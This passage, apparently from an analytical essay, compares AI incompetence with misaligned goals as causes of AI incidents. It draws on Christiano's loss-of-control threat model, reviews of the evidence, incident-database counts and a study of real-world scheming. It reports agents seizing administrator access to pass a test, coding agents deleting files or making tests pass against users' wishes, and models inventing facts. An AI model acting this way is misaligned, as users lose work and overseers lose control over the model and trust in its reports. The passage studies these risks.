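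In the argument, wrong goals also make the failure more likely to happen when recovery is impossible, because systems that had been behaving well would then have a reason to stop. That step is open to doubt, since the systems with the most influence could also lose the most in a collapse. Wrong goals also explain why people would not regain control afterwards. Christiano calls this the key difference from a normal accident, because the survivors would still face powerful, influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

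Incompetence alone could cause the breakdown, but the permanent loss of control that Christiano describes requires AI with the wrong goals. After a collapse caused only by incompetence, no machine would work against the survivors, who could repair the systems or abandon them. Whether enough people would survive to do that depends on how long they could live without automation and whether anyone still had the skills to replace it. The Patriot officers lost such skills on a small scale when their ability to track targets "atrophied".

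No known automation failure has yet left a society unable to recover. The CrowdStrike outage shows how quickly many copies of the same software can fail, but people repaired nearly all of the damage within days.

### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

The asymmetry would be of little use if nobody could tell a capability failure from the pursuit of a wrong goal. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed six AI researchers, none of them sceptical of the risk. She found that goal misgeneralization is often hard to distinguish from capability misgeneralization, because in practice a wrong goal can make a system incompetent. For example, a skin-cancer classifier that has learned to look for rulers will be bad at finding cancer in pictures without them.

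Hadshar finds it mildly reassuring that people are unlikely to deploy a system if its badly misgeneralized goal also makes it perform poorly. But the poor performance will show up in tests only if they differ enough from the training data. The classifier could perform well if a hospital tested it on more pictures from the same clinic, with rulers beside the same kinds of tumour.

The review also found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization and no convincing real-world case of an AI system seeking power. The second finding now needs revision. Hadshar follows the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in defining power-seeking as active efforts by a system to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. The agents that took administrator-level access at Hugging Face come close to meeting this definition, although they sought the access only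 as a means of passing a test.

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a 2026 essay on the blog Thing of Things, argues that many apparent cases of incompetence are really misalignment. A military drone that shoots a child may be unable to aim, which is incompetence, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them, which is misalignment. The essay applies the same distinction to language models. Training rewards a model when it guesses correctly but not when it admits ignorance, so it learns to make things up. A coding agent that deletes important files could have left them alone, but it has learned to make tests pass instead of doing what the user wants.

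The explanation of guessing is plausible, but the coding example is less clear. The essay itself allows that an agent may sincerely try to help and still not understand which files the user wants to keep. This failure to understand is a lack of ability. In a comment, a reader objected that if every departure from ideal behaviour counts as misalignment, so does any ordinary software bug. The reader thought the concept was worth studying because it described a new kind of failure, in which a machine acts as if it were hostile.

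The essay calls a drone that cannot aim "much, much safer" than one that shoots people in hats, because the first kills only by coincidence. How often that happens depends on where the drone is used. A drone that fires wildly over an empty desert may hit nobody, but over a crowded market it could kill more people than the drone that targets hats, especially if few people there wear them.

The difficulty of classifying failures is more of a problem for counting them than for the asymmetry. To estimate how large an accident could become, people can ask whether the system could gain access, copy itself or delay its shutdown, and whether it did. MCAS could do none of these things, whether people call its fault a false belief or a wrong target. The distinction matters more for a system with those abilities, because it affects whether better information would make the system safer.

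### Counting incidents by cause

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, publishes counts covering 988 incidents, sorted by a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository. These counts seem to show how often such incidents happen.

| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| — of which lack of capability or robustness | 253 |
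| — of which all other causes, including AI pursuing its own goals | 8 at most |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |

On these figures, incidents from lack of capability outnumber those from AI pursuing its own goals by at least 31 to one, though the coding is too uncertain to support that exact ratio. A language model assigned the labels, and Mylius, who developed the method, calls the work a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). In spot-checks, the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of cases. Mylius says to treat patterns in the data as illustrative until further checks.

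People do not always agree about incidents either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When human raters decided whether reports matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles, their average kappa was 0.56, while a language model averaged 0.69 with the humans. The test used very few pairs of raters, and deciding whether a report matches a question may be easier than deciding what caused the incident.

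The categories also overlap. The cost-predicting tool could count as discrimination and a chatbot's invented facts as misinformation, but either could also be a capability failure or the result of a badly chosen objective. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They also say that nobody has applied any of the database's classification schemes to all of its incidents, whereas according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, its own tracker covers them all.

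Even if one in five of the 253 incidents were misclassified and really involved wrong goals, capability failures would still outnumber incidents with wrong goals by more than three to one. The counts therefore support Domingos's description of the past. They are weaker evidence about the present, because the share of incidents that the tracker attributes to lack of capability fell between 2021 and 2025. That decline does not necessarily mean that AI systems failed less often, since incidents of fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of the total.

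In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They searched conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X and found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*.

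The two counts are not comparable. According to the article, the study included systems that acted against a user's intentions, even without clear deception. A coding agent that ignored a freeze could therefore count as scheming in the study and as a lack of capability in the incident database. People also tend to post surprising conversations, so the study shows that such behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

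Common Dreams reported that the acts of deception the study found were largely "low-stakes". Shaffer Shane and colleagues warned that similar behaviour could be catastrophic in health care, the military or national infrastructure. Moving the same system to a more dangerous job would increase the maximum harm it could cause, even if the behaviour became no more frequent.

Incident counts also don't measure severity. A plane crash and a rude chatbot may each get one entry in a database. Sidhu and colleagues note that people have not settled whether repeated failures of one system are one incident or many. Rare disasters may also be missing from the data. If one capability failure in every 250 led to a disaster worse than any on record, a sample of 253 failures would still have a 36% chance of containing none.

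Before the outage, CrowdStrike had released four patterns of the new type between March and late April 2024, and all four worked. No one could tell from those successes how much damage a faulty fifth release could do, because that depended on how many computers would load it at once and how hard they would be to repair.
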